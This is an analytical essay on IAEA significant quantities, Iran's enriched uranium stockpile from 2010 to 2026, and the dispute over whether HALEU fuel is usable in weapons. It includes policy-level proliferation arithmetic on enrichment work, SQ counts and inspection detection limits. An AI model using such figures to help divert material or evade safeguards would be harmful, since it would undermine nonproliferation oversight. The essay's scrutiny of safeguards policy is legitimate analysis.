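The American thresholds apply to the amount a site holds, while an SQ is an amount that has gone missing, so the comparison is less damning for the IAEA than it looks. A laboratory with 3 kg of plutonium needs strong guards before it has lost anything. Guarding it too heavily wastes some money, whereas a false alarm in safeguards may lead to an accusation against a government. A regulator can therefore reasonably require precautions for a smaller amount than the loss an international agency undertakes to detect. For oxides, the Energy Department's thresholds are also not far below the IAEA's.

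However, a government with laboratories and time should need less material than a gang of thieves, so on that ground alone the SQ should be the smaller number. The agency also cannot rely on the difficulty of collecting material from several places, because a government controls all of them. These considerations justify a difference between the two kinds of rule, but it is hard to see how they would produce a safeguards figure four or five times the American one.

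A lax IAEA detection goal could also weaken protection against theft, even though the agency has no authority over how countries guard their material. Lyman recounts that Marvin Miller wanted the IAEA to treat its detection goals as real performance standards partly because this would push countries to account for nuclear material strictly enough to deter theft.

### Too loose for some materials, too tight for others

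Cochran and Paine proposed much the same reduction for every direct-use material. Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko took a more selective approach in an article published online in 2017. They compared the SQs of different materials with one another and with the categories that national regulators use, and concluded that some materials may be under-regulated while others face disproportionately tight accounting. If so, the IAEA could make safeguards more effective and save money by moving effort from the second group to the first, though they acknowledged that changes would have drawbacks.

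The single value for LEU can be wrong in both directions. One SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235 whether the uranium is natural or enriched to just under 20 percent. At just under 20 percent, one SQ weighs a little over 375 kg and contains as much uranium-235 as three SQs of HEU. Cochran calculated that a state enriching this batch to weapons grade would still have about three SQs of HEU, because it would lose very little uranium-235. A government could therefore take uranium at this enrichment containing 70 kg of uranium-235, remain below one SQ, and have the raw material for nearly three SQs of HEU.

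In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had made the opposite complaint, that 75 to 100 kg was too small compared with the 25 kg for HEU. Both complaints have merit. The 75 kg value looks strict for natural uranium, which needs a great deal of enrichment before it is useful in a weapon, but lax for uranium at 19.9 percent, for which most of that work is already done. This was less of a problem when most LEU was ordinary power reactor fuel enriched to under 5 percent.

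The IAEA could address this without reconsidering the 8 kg and 25 kg figures. In 2009 James Larrimore, who helped to write the agency's Safeguards Criteria, suggested changing the timeliness goal for LEU in some countries and redefining the natural uranium and plutonium categories in others. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, a paper from 2023 or later, he described the SQ as one of several basic parameters, along with detection probabilities, timeliness goals and types of material, and wrote that his suggestions "could still be taken up".

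### Would halving the SQ double the inspections?

The usual objection to a lower SQ is the extra work. In December 2025 Moore wrote that lowering the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, because inspectors have to come often enough to prevent the diversion of an SQ between visits.

This is right for a plant that produces or processes material at a steady rate. If a government could remove at most 8 kg in two months without attracting attention, it could remove 4 kg in one. But the IAEA bases its timeliness goals mainly on conversion times, not on dividing an SQ by a rate. For separated plutonium the goal is one month, whether a store holds 10 kg or 10 tonnes. A government could take either 4 kg or 8 kg from the store in one night, so halving the SQ gives no direct reason to inspect twice a month.

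Cutting the SQs could also lead to more visits indirectly. Cochran noted that a substantial cut could significantly affect conversion times, but did not estimate by how much. Cochran and Paine also expected that inspectors would have to visit small stocks more often, in case a government combined several of them. A site with 5 kg of plutonium holds less than one SQ today but would hold more than one if the SQ were 4 kg.

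Inspectors would do most of the additional work during each visit. In the store with 100 cans, halving the SQ raises the sample needed for a 90 percent chance of detection from 44 cans to 69, an increase of a little over half. For a 20 percent chance, the sample rises from 6 to 11. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, halving the SQ always raises the number of items to check to less than twice the original, apart from rounding. Even with the NRDC's 1 kg, the sample for a 90 percent chance would be 90 cans, roughly twice the present number.

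Lowering the SQ might change little at a power reactor. Inspectors already count every spent fuel assembly, and the three-month detection goal for irradiated fuel would not automatically change. At a large reprocessing plant, a lower SQ would mostly widen the gap between the amount inspectors aim to detect and the amount their instruments can detect. The extra work would also fall unevenly because the IAEA concentrates its effort on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle (IAEA, 2014).

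So Moore's doubling is better read as a rough upper estimate for some plants than as a rule for all of them. Others have used the same multiple for different cuts. Kyd, responding to a proposal for an eightfold reduction, said costs could double. Henry Sokolski, director of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, told Al Jazeera that the agency should cut the SQs by more than half and make inspections at least twice as frequent. None of them published a calculation, and the IAEA has not published a plant-by-plant estimate that would settle the matter.

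### Why the values have stayed the same

Officials most readily cite money as the reason for not lowering the quantities. Yet even doubling safeguards spending in 1994 would have added only about $68 million a year worldwide, less than the $100 million clean-out at Tokai. That was small compared with the size of the nuclear industry or the danger, but the IAEA depends on what its members will pay. Carlson, a former SAGSI chairman and former alternate governor on the IAEA's Board, complained in *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards* (2018) of chronic underfunding and of governments that put sovereignty ahead of a system protecting all of them.

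The argument that a goal must be attainable is stronger against 1 kg than against 4 kg. Inspectors learn little about where to work harder from a goal they cannot meet at any large plant, and governments might stop taking it seriously. But inspectors often cannot meet the 8 kg goal at such plants either. If that were enough reason to reject a goal, the agency would have to raise the present value. Cochran and Paine thought the agency was wrong to let the weaknesses of certain plants influence its estimate of the danger.

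One argument for keeping the present SQ is that everyone knows the unit, so figures given in it can be compared. Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012), in *Significant Quantities Rant*, agreed that Cochran and Paine had argued "convincingly" for lower values in at least some contexts. They still found the SQ useful, because governments have agreed on it and it does not require anyone to judge the skill of a particular country's designers. They mainly objected to its misuse. The White House had announced that removing more than 400 kg of HEU from over ten countries took away enough for 16 bombs, which is 400 divided by 25. But the 25 kg SQ counts only the uranium-235. At the average enrichment they assumed, 36 percent, the material contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

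A common unit is convenient, and revising it need not destroy old comparisons, because anyone can convert a stock from old SQs into new ones. Comparisons of the agency's own performance have become harder even though the SQ has stayed the same, because the agency publishes fewer results. In an analysis published by the Washington think tank FDD, Heinonen (2017), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, explains that inspectors used to measure their work against both a quantity goal and a timeliness goal, and that in practice the agency gave more weight to quantity. He adds that the guidelines still set minimum goals for plants and countries, but the annual safeguards report no longer gives the results. In 2010 the agency also stopped reporting its performance in verifying direct-use material.

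The strongest practical obstacle to lowering the SQs is probably the need for agreement among governments. The values are guidelines without legal force, so they are easy to change on paper, but a lower SQ would bring more intrusive inspections to countries that have done nothing wrong. Larrimore recalls that countries with large nuclear programs already felt over-inspected in the 1990s and pressed the agency to be more efficient. Carlson describes how Russia and others have more recently challenged the agency's tailored country plans. A proposal to revise the SQs would give them another chance to argue about how much inspection they must accept.

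The agency also had more urgent work. Pellaud wrote to the NRDC that the IAEA was studying possible changes to the values together with new measures against undeclared activities, and would take a proposal to its Board in March 1995. The new measures led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, but the SQs stayed the same. The foreword to the Office of Technology Assessment's background paper *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (September 1995) described the misuse of known material as only part of the proliferation problem, and "probably not the most important part".

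The known violations support that choice of priorities. In Carlson's account, Iraq had a secret program with no obvious links to its declared one, North Korea had failed to declare earlier activities, Iran concealed several parts of its program, and Syria was building an undeclared reactor. Inspectors looking for 1 kg instead of 8 kg at declared plants would not have found these programs any sooner. The closest thing to an exception is Romania in 1992, a small case involving material that was then exempt from safeguards. But the list includes only violations that were discovered, and inspectors would be most likely to miss a slow diversion from a large bulk plant.

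## 2010 to 2026: the numbers in the dispute over Iran

In most countries, only inspectors and plant operators pay attention to the SQ and the 20 percent line, but presidents and newspapers have argued about them in Iran's case for more than fifteen years.

Iran had been enriching uranium to about 5 percent, the level used in power reactor fuel. In February 2010 it began enriching some of it to almost 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s. The explanation was plausible, if incomplete. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) confirms that the reactor runs on 20 percent fuel, and American officials had spent three decades persuading research reactor operators around the world to switch to fuel at that level.

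The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. Under the IAEA's system, crossing the 20 percent line changes only how small a loss of uranium inspectors must be able to detect and how soon they must detect it. The UN Security Council had told Iran in 2006 to suspend enrichment altogether, so enriching to any level defied the Council. Governments still found 20 percent much more alarming than 5 percent, mainly because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by that point.

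### Most of the work comes first

Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 percent, even though it is less than a quarter of the way there in percentage points. Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2012 that a country with 20 percent uranium had already done about 90 percent of the enrichment work. The NRC staff estimated in 1979 that even reaching 3 percent takes about half the work.

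Enrichment gets much easier toward the end because it mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, four of those 140 are left, and at 90 percent there is one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. A country that has reached 20 percent has therefore already removed about 136 of the original 140, although the work is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed.

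At least one politician set a limit that depended on the amount of uranium as well as its enrichment. In September 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. Iran had been enriching uranium to 20 percent for more than two years by then, and he drew the line at the point where it would have enough of that uranium to move on to the final stage. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent in January 2014, under an interim agreement.

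### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached a fuller agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of this enriched uranium. For ten years, it would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

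The 300 kg referred to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and included about 203 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that much uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of one SQ of LEU. This is close to the 6.2 kg of uranium-235 that a country could have held in 20 percent uranium under the 1954 mass cap.

Each of the three limits covered a gap in the others. If the agreement had limited only enrichment, Iran could have accumulated tonnes of 3.67 percent uranium, with about half the work toward weapons grade already done. A limit on the stock alone would have let it keep 200 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The limit on centrifuges determined how fast Iran could enrich uranium if it decided to break the other two. American officials said that, together, the limits would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough HEU for one weapon, compared with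 two or three months before the agreement.

The agreement covered much more than these three numbers. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists eighteen groups of commitments, including centrifuge research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, reprocessing, and access for inspectors. It puts the cost of checking them, together with the Additional Protocol, at 10.4 million euros a year.

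President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on May 8, 2018. Exactly a year later, Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. In July 2019 it exceeded first the 300 kg limit and then the 3.67 percent limit. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, reports that Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent on January 4, 2021, and began enriching to 60 percent on April 17. The breaches of the lower limits therefore gave about eighteen months' warning before Iran reached the 20 percent line.

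The limits on centrifuges were the hardest to keep verifying. Iran stopped implementing the agreement altogether in February 2021 and had the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment removed in June 2022. The IAEA therefore lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and says it will not be able to restore that knowledge. It could still measure Iran's declared enriched uranium until June 2025, because ordinary safeguards already gave inspectors access to it. A rule that combines several limits is safer than a single line, but checking some of those limits may require access that a government can withdraw.

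### How the stock grew

By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants, some of them much faster than the types the agreement allowed it to use for production. Its stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent had more than tripled in sixteen months. The first two figures below come from Friess and colleagues, who took them from IAEA reports, and the last two come from the IAEA. The conversion to SQs assumes all the uranium was at 60 percent, so the results are upper limits.

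| Date | Uranium enriched to up to 60 percent | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2024 | 123.5 kg | 74 kg | 3.0 |
| February 8, 2025 | 274.8 kg | 165 kg | 6.6 |
| May 17, 2025 | 408.6 kg | 245 kg | 9.8 |
| June 13, 2025 | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Part of the increase was a political signal. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution against Iran, and Iran retaliated against the resolution's Western sponsors by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Between February and May 2025, Iran added about one SQ of this uranium a month.

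Uranium enriched to 60 percent was a small part of Iran's enriched stock. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, including 6,024.4 kg enriched to up to 5 percent, 2,391.1 kg to up to 2 percent, and 184.1 kg to up to 20 percent.

### Ten bombs

News reports usually describe the 440.9 kg as enough for ten bombs, rounding down from 10.6 SQs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also told the Associated Press that the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to make weapons. According to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, he added that this does not mean Iran has such a weapon. The IAEA is just as guarded in defining an SQ as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded".

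The figure depends heavily on the size chosen for one SQ. If it were 3 kg, as Cochran and Paine proposed, instead of 25 kg, the same stock would come to 88 SQs and make a far more frightening headline.

The usual count of ten bombs also leaves out all uranium below the 20 percent line. Iran's six tonnes of 5 percent uranium contained up to 301 kg of uranium-235, more than the 265 kg in its 60 percent stock. By the IAEA's table, the 5 percent uranium amounts to about four SQs because it is LEU. Omitting it is reasonable in a count of material close to weapons grade, but a reader who sees only that count would not guess that Iran had already done more than half the work of enriching these six tonnes to weapons grade.

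The 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to "up to 20 percent" is hard to count in SQs because that description puts it right at the boundary. It was about half an SQ if all of it was just below 20 percent, and about one and a half if all of it was at exactly 20 percent.

To make a weapon, Iran would probably want to enrich the uranium further, to weapons grade. It would also have to convert the gas to metal, make the other parts of the weapon, and find a way to deliver it. The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the IAEA reported damage to the area at Isfahan where Iran could produce uranium metal. Yet the count was ten both before and after the attacks. Because it measures only material, it did not reflect what may have been the largest setback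 to Iran's nuclear program in decades.

Counting SQs also leaves out intent. At the end of 2023, states without nuclear weapons held 156 SQs of HEU under comprehensive safeguards, according to IAEA figures that Friess and colleagues cite. Iran's stock six weeks later was about three SQs. Hardly anyone describes the rest as 150 bombs, because people don't expect the countries that hold it to build them. So Iran's ten are worrying mostly because of what people believe about Iran, and dividing a stock by 25 kg can't show whether those beliefs are right.

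People read the evidence on Iran's intent in opposite ways. On May 31, 2025, the IAEA gave its members a long assessment of Iran's past undeclared work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found clear evidence in it that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit program. Israel said in response to the agency's findings that Iran's level of enrichment "has no civilian justification whatsoever" (Fortune, 2025). Both statements can be true. A government may accumulate 60 percent uranium to shorten the path to a weapon, to have something to trade away, or for both reasons, and an inspector would see the same material in each case.

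### What inspectors know in late 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, not its enrichment level. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The United States and Israel began a second round of attacks on February 28, 2026.

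Between the two wars, according to PBS, Iran let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant under construction. Since the second war began, inspectors have inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again on September 12–15. Bushehr is among the least worrying sites because it runs on Russian-supplied uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) notes.

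The IAEA knows fairly precisely what Iran had on June 13, 2025. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg, which contained at most a fifth of an SQ of uranium-235. But in June 2026 it wrote that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile". It also could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it had left.

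The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 60 percent uranium is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. But the images can't show how much uranium is in the tunnels or how enriched it is.

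The greatest uncertainty may be about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, Reuters reported. If the plant is intact and holds working centrifuges, Iran could carry out the "further enrichment" assumed in the ten-bomb count much more easily than the damage elsewhere suggests.

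An interim deal between the United States and Iran was supposed to bring inspectors back. In June 2026 Grossi indicated that they would visit the enrichment sites, a step that ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) called a key part of the deal. No visit had taken place by November, when Iran told the agency that discussions could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran said it would return to full safeguards when conditions allowed. At a Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling," according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

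The agency has a one-month goal for a single SQ of HEU, but its inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of more than ten SQs for almost eighteen months. The count of ten bombs is therefore old, and Iran could have moved, lost or further enriched some of the material since then.

### Was 20 percent a useful warning?

The case for the line is that everyone could see Iran cross it, with little dispute about when. Even a minister who knew nothing about centrifuges could also understand that Iran had gone from the level of power reactor fuel to the edge of what the IAEA regards as weapon-usable. Iran had a civil use for 20 percent fuel, but its hundreds of kilograms at 60 percent were much harder to explain.

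However, a line at 20 percent can make everything below it look safe. Iran could have done most of the enrichment work needed for several weapons without crossing that line, by accumulating enough uranium enriched to 5 percent. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement evidently understood this, since they set the enrichment limit far below 20 percent and also capped the stockpile.

The 20 percent line also makes all enrichment levels above it look alike. Uranium at 20, 60 and 90 percent has the same 25 kg SQ and, if unirradiated, the same one-month detection goal. Iran's move from 20 to 60 percent in April 2021 was one of the most serious of the dispute, but it changed neither number. The IAEA's wording has since become more specific. In September 2025 it described Iran as the only state without nuclear weapons under the NPT to have produced HEU. In June 2026 it described Iran as the only such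 state to have produced uranium enriched to up to 60 percent.

The 20 percent line seems to have worked as a warning, though a late one. Iran's enrichment to that level drew attention in 2010 and again in January 2021. The line could give no further warning once Iran had crossed it, so over the next four years, as Iran accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, governments had to follow the actual enrichment level and the size of the stock.

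## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over fuel just under 20 percent

While diplomats argued over Iran's uranium above the 20 percent line, American reactor companies were planning to use many tonnes of uranium just below it. This fuel, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), is often enriched to 19.75 percent. The IAEA gives it the same SQ and one-year detection goal as ordinary power station fuel. In June 2024, five scientists argued in *Science* that a government or terrorist group could use much of it in a weapon without enriching it further, but the nuclear industry strongly disagreed.

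### Why designers stop at 19.75 percent

The reasons for wanting HALEU depend on the reactor. In a very small one, many neutrons escape the core into the shielding instead of splitting uranium, so the fuel needs more uranium-235 to compensate. Some of these "microreactors" cannot start without HALEU.

Other designs use TRISO fuel, which consists of spheres less than a millimeter across, each surrounded by protective layers. Cosgrove and Read (2024) explain in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* that TRISO fuel survives the extreme temperatures of some accidents, and that its reactors run hot enough to supply heat to industry. But the uranium-238 in the small spheres absorbs more neutrons, and the cores are often long and narrow, so still more neutrons escape.

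Fast reactors have plenty of neutrons but need a high concentration of fissile material to sustain a chain reaction. Uranium fuel for them must be enriched above 12 percent. The best-known American example is Natrium, a 345-megawatt reactor planned by TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that Natrium's fuel will average 18.5 percent enrichment and that the fuel for Aurora, a 50-megawatt reactor planned by Oklo, will be enriched to 19.75 percent. HALEU also lets a reactor produce more power and run longer on its fuel, which improves its economics.

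Kemp and colleagues explain in their *Science* article why so many designs use 19.75 percent fuel. More uranium-235 almost always makes a designer's job easier, but governments discourage the use of HEU, so designers go about as high as they can without reaching 20 percent. The remaining quarter of a percentage point presumably leaves room for small variations in manufacturing and measurement. Research reactors had already set the precedent, since the United States and Russia converted many of them to 19.75 percent fuel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those reactors had run on HEU, so the conversion greatly reduced their enrichment, whereas 19.75 percent is a large increase for power reactors, which have used less than 5 percent.

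### From kilograms to tonnes

The amounts of fuel have changed even more than the enrichment. A typical exported research reactor of the late 1950s held 20 to 30 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Lyman (2025) writes in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* that the new projects need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

A core with 5 tonnes of uranium at 19.75 percent would contain about 990 kg of uranium-235, or about 13 SQs by the IAEA's table. If the IAEA classed the same fuel as direct-use material, it would count as almost 40, and inspectors would have a month instead of a year to detect the loss of one SQ.

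In July 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's lobbying group, asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available every year by the late 2020s. Enriched to 19.75 percent, one year's supply would contain more uranium-235 than all the HEU that the United States had exported as research reactor fuel by 1978. The request caused little concern at the time. Kemp and colleagues think this was because generations of nuclear professionals had mistaken the legal boundary at 20 percent for a technical one.

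Part of the case against stricter controls on this material had been that holdings were small. The 1954 memorandum capped them, and regulators later doubted that thieves would rob several research reactors to collect enough for a weapon. With the new designs, one reactor could hold more than a thief could have collected from dozens of the old ones. That removes this part of the case, though it doesn't prove that the material is usable in a weapon.

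### The case for a lower line

Kemp and colleagues argue that uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, down to about 12 percent, could make a practical weapon. They would therefore restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent or, if companies continued to use higher enrichments, require "security-relevant quantities" to be guarded as strictly as HEU and plutonium. They do not say what those quantities are.

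The article's evidence is a calculation based on a simple formula that weapons scientists developed during the Second World War to estimate the force of an explosion. It takes the formula's inputs from published data and approximates some of the constants, which come from classified tests. Nobody has published a test of such a weapon. The article concludes that a single one of the new reactors would pose serious security concerns "if the weapons usability of HALEU is borne out".

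The five are well qualified to raise the question. They include Edwin Lyman; Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb; and Frank von Hippel, a co-founder of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. But settling the question would take classified work, and they did not claim that their expertise could replace it. Their first recommendation was that Congress have the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) commission a new review by experts at the weapons laboratories. Because NNSA is part of the Energy Department, which was paying to develop HALEU, they wanted outsiders with security clearances to check the result. They suggested the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, or JASON, a group of scientists that advises it on defense. Kemp and Garwin disclosed that they belonged to JASON.

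They concede that designing such a weapon "would not be without its challenges" and that it would need much more material than a traditional one. They think these problems can be overcome, partly because experts once raised similar doubts about plutonium from power reactors, which the United States then used successfully in a test. They also point out that information and software useful for designing weapons have spread, so controlling the material matters more than it did in the 1960s.

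The article's most quoted claim is that countries with unrestricted HALEU "would be only days away from a bomb". By the IAEA's conversion times, "days" is fair for a well-prepared government with metal fuel, if HALEU is as usable as HEU. It is an exaggeration for a country that has only bought a reactor, and probably for TRISO fuel too.

### What Carson Mark told Congress

Both sides cite the 1984 testimony of J. Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos division head. Kemp and colleagues use it to support a limit near 10 percent, but Cosgrove and Read reread it and found it more qualified than the article suggests. Mark said it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at 10 percent, but called the penalties "quite tremendous". He also said making a bomb was much harder than some people had claimed. The hearing concerned a proposal to convert reactors to 20 percent fuel, but he was willing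 to consider 50 percent fuel.

Kemp and colleagues would have represented Mark better by including these qualifications. But Cosgrove and Read do not deny that he thought 10 percent possible, and his testimony counts against treating 20 percent as a physical boundary. He described HEU as "a whole area of different materials" and warned against black-and-white categories. He seems to have thought that difficulty gradually increases as enrichment falls. On that view, a sharp line at 12 percent would be as artificial as the one at 20, although it could still be safer.

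### The industry's reply

On September 3, 2024, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, published an open letter to the editor of *Science*. The society said that specialists in its fuel cycle and nonproliferation divisions had reviewed the article and were not convinced. Its main objection was that the United States should not change definitions alone when governments had agreed on them through the IAEA. It argued that doing so would make it harder for the United States and its allies to meet their nonproliferation goals.

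The letter doesn't explain how, but if American companies could sell only 12 percent fuel, a foreign buyer might go to a supplier that still offered 19.75 percent. Washington would then have less influence over what the buyer did with the fuel. Britain had announced subsidies for HALEU production in January 2024, and France was looking into producing it.

The society's account of where the definitions came from is weaker. It says that the international community adopted them after "carefully considering the real risks" at every level of enrichment. There may have been such an assessment, but nobody has published it. The surviving documents show that American officials first drew the line for exports, partly to keep reactors affordable, and that other governments accepted it later.

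The letter also argues that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of attempted diversion. This record is reassuring about research reactors, but it is much weaker evidence about power reactors, because no government could have learned from a stock of a few kilograms whether inspectors would notice a loss from several tonnes. The letter credits the IAEA's programs with physical protection measures, but each country is responsible for guarding its own material, and the IAEA can only advise.

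The society made two technical objections. The first was that the article called material "weapons-usable" merely because it has a finite critical mass. That is inaccurate, since Kemp and colleagues put the limit for a finite critical mass at about 6 percent enrichment and their practical limit at about 12. The second objection is stronger. The society wrote that building a weapon from HALEU would be very complex, and "even impossible for certain fuel types", especially when a reactor's fuel is difficult to take apart. Kemp and colleagues base their estimates on enrichment and amount, and pay little attention to the form of the fuel.

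The letter also accused the five of deciding in advance the outcome of the study they were asking for. That criticism is fair, because they wrote that a key outcome of the study "should be" a lower limit.

The society then asked why scientists with security clearances would discuss the subject in public if their claims were true. The worry about secrecy is reasonable, but it is a poor argument about HALEU because it would count against any public warning on the subject. The society deferred to NNSA on the technical question. It agreed that the proliferation risks of HALEU "merit careful consideration", but said the existing international system could handle them.

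The two sides argued again in *Science* on January 31, 2025. Lisa Marshall, the society's president, repeated that any new definition needed international cooperation. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that nuclear security is each state's responsibility, and that international standards had often started with early American studies. They added that the IAEA's standards dated from a time when only research reactors used HALEU, in small amounts.

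The two sides were arguing about different rules. The United States can change how its own companies guard HALEU on its own, but it cannot do the same with the IAEA's division between direct-use and indirect-use material. A stricter American guarding rule would also do nothing to stop a foreign government from diverting fuel it had legally bought.

### Weighing the costs

Cosgrove and Read think both the weapon calculation and the account of its costs are poor. They doubt that the wartime formula applies to uranium below 20 percent. They write that the formula, if used without regard to its limits, would also predict a large explosion at 6 percent, where Kemp and colleagues themselves consider a weapon impractical. Cosgrove and Read's own simulations suggested that HALEU would behave much less favorably than ordinary weapons material, and that some of the formula's simplifying assumptions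 would probably fail.

This is a strong criticism of the method, but it leaves the conclusion open, because a formula can be unreliable in this range and still give roughly the right answer. Cosgrove and Read acknowledge that it is "nearly impossible" to measure the difficulty of a HALEU weapon without classified information. To their knowledge, no weapons laboratory has ever tested a HALEU weapon of the more advanced type they consider. They take this as a sign that such a weapon is difficult to make, although a country with plenty of HEU and plutonium would have had little reason to try.

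More broadly, they argue that a regulator should set the enrichment limit by weighing risks against benefits. Governments already tolerate some risk from civil nuclear power. Spent fuel contains plutonium usable in weapons, for example, and removing that risk would probably mean giving up uranium-fueled reactors altogether. Cosgrove and Read therefore ask what a limit of 10 or 12 percent would cost. Kemp and colleagues had covered this in a single sentence, writing that many designs could go ahead with "only modest economic consequences".

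The source for that sentence is a microreactor workshop report that describes itself as a first assessment and work in progress. The only relevant result Cosgrove and Read could find in it was that, for microreactors, staying below roughly 10 percent keeps fuel costs down, and the longer fuel life that higher enrichment would allow brings little economic benefit. They see no reason to apply this to other kinds of reactor.

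By their account, the effects would vary widely. Larger reactors with TRISO fuel should work with less than 10 percent enrichment, but smaller ones would not be viable. Uranium-fueled fast reactors would become impossible, and their designers would have to use plutonium instead. That would be a perverse result for a rule against proliferation, since no one disputes that plutonium is direct-use material.

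Cosgrove and Read do not estimate what any of this would cost or how likely a theft or diversion would be. A risk-benefit appraisal needs both estimates, so they describe the right calculation but do not carry it out. They also say little about the alternative in the *Science* article, which is to allow 19.75 percent fuel and guard it like HEU. That option would not make any reactor physically impossible, but it could make a microreactor uneconomic if such a small plant had to pay for the same guards as a weapons-material factory.

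They agree with Kemp and colleagues on one thing: their request for a new study is reasonable.

### The study that everyone recommended

Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, replied to the *Science* article on January 2, 2025. She noted that every article in the exchange had recommended that NNSA evaluate the risk. The agency and its laboratories had been collecting data and evaluating HALEU regularly, she wrote, and Los Alamos had recently done an experiment with TRISO fuel. She said the reports were largely classified but the agency used them to advise others. NNSA was also "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report".

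Kemp welcomed the announcement and asked the Academies to look at all the advanced fuels and at unusual kinds of weapon. But Hruby's letter came less than three weeks before a change of administration. On January 16 Donald Trump announced he had chosen Brandon Williams, a former congressman and submarine officer, to run NNSA. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that month that the study was still expected to go forward.

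Almost two years later, neither NNSA nor the Academies appears to have announced that the study has started, announced its cancellation, or published a result. The Academies have organized public webinars on related subjects, including *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, about building safeguards into new reactors early, but these can't replace a review by people with access to the classified evidence. Such a review may be under way in secret, but an unclassified summary for policymakers was one of the main things Kemp and colleagues had asked for.

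*DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter of NNSA's nonproliferation office, says the office uses its expertise to "accelerate the American commercial nuclear industry". Among other things, the office dilutes surplus HEU to make HALEU for companies. This helps nonproliferation by the usual measure, since a given amount of uranium-235 counts for only a third as many SQs after dilution. But an office that supplies HALEU has an obvious interest in the finding that HALEU is safe to supply, which strengthens the case for an outside review.

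### How the United States guards HALEU

The American rules on theft are the part of this dispute that has moved furthest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses the three levels of protection in place since 1979, known as Categories I (the strictest), II and III. As NRC's *Security & Safeguards of New Fuels* explains, a large stock of HALEU at 10 percent or more is in Category II, however large it gets. (The NRC, like the American Nuclear Society, uses "HALEU" for everything from 5 percent up, while the critics start at 10.)

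The Category II rules are the least modernized of the three. After September 11, 2001, government studies found weaknesses that the old rules did not address, and the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants in Categories I and III. The only sites in Category II were research and other non-power reactors. Their operators agreed to extra measures in 2002 and 2003, but the NRC did not write new general requirements for the category. This was reasonable while hardly anyone held such material, but it left no updated general requirements for the new fuel plants, which would fall in Category II.

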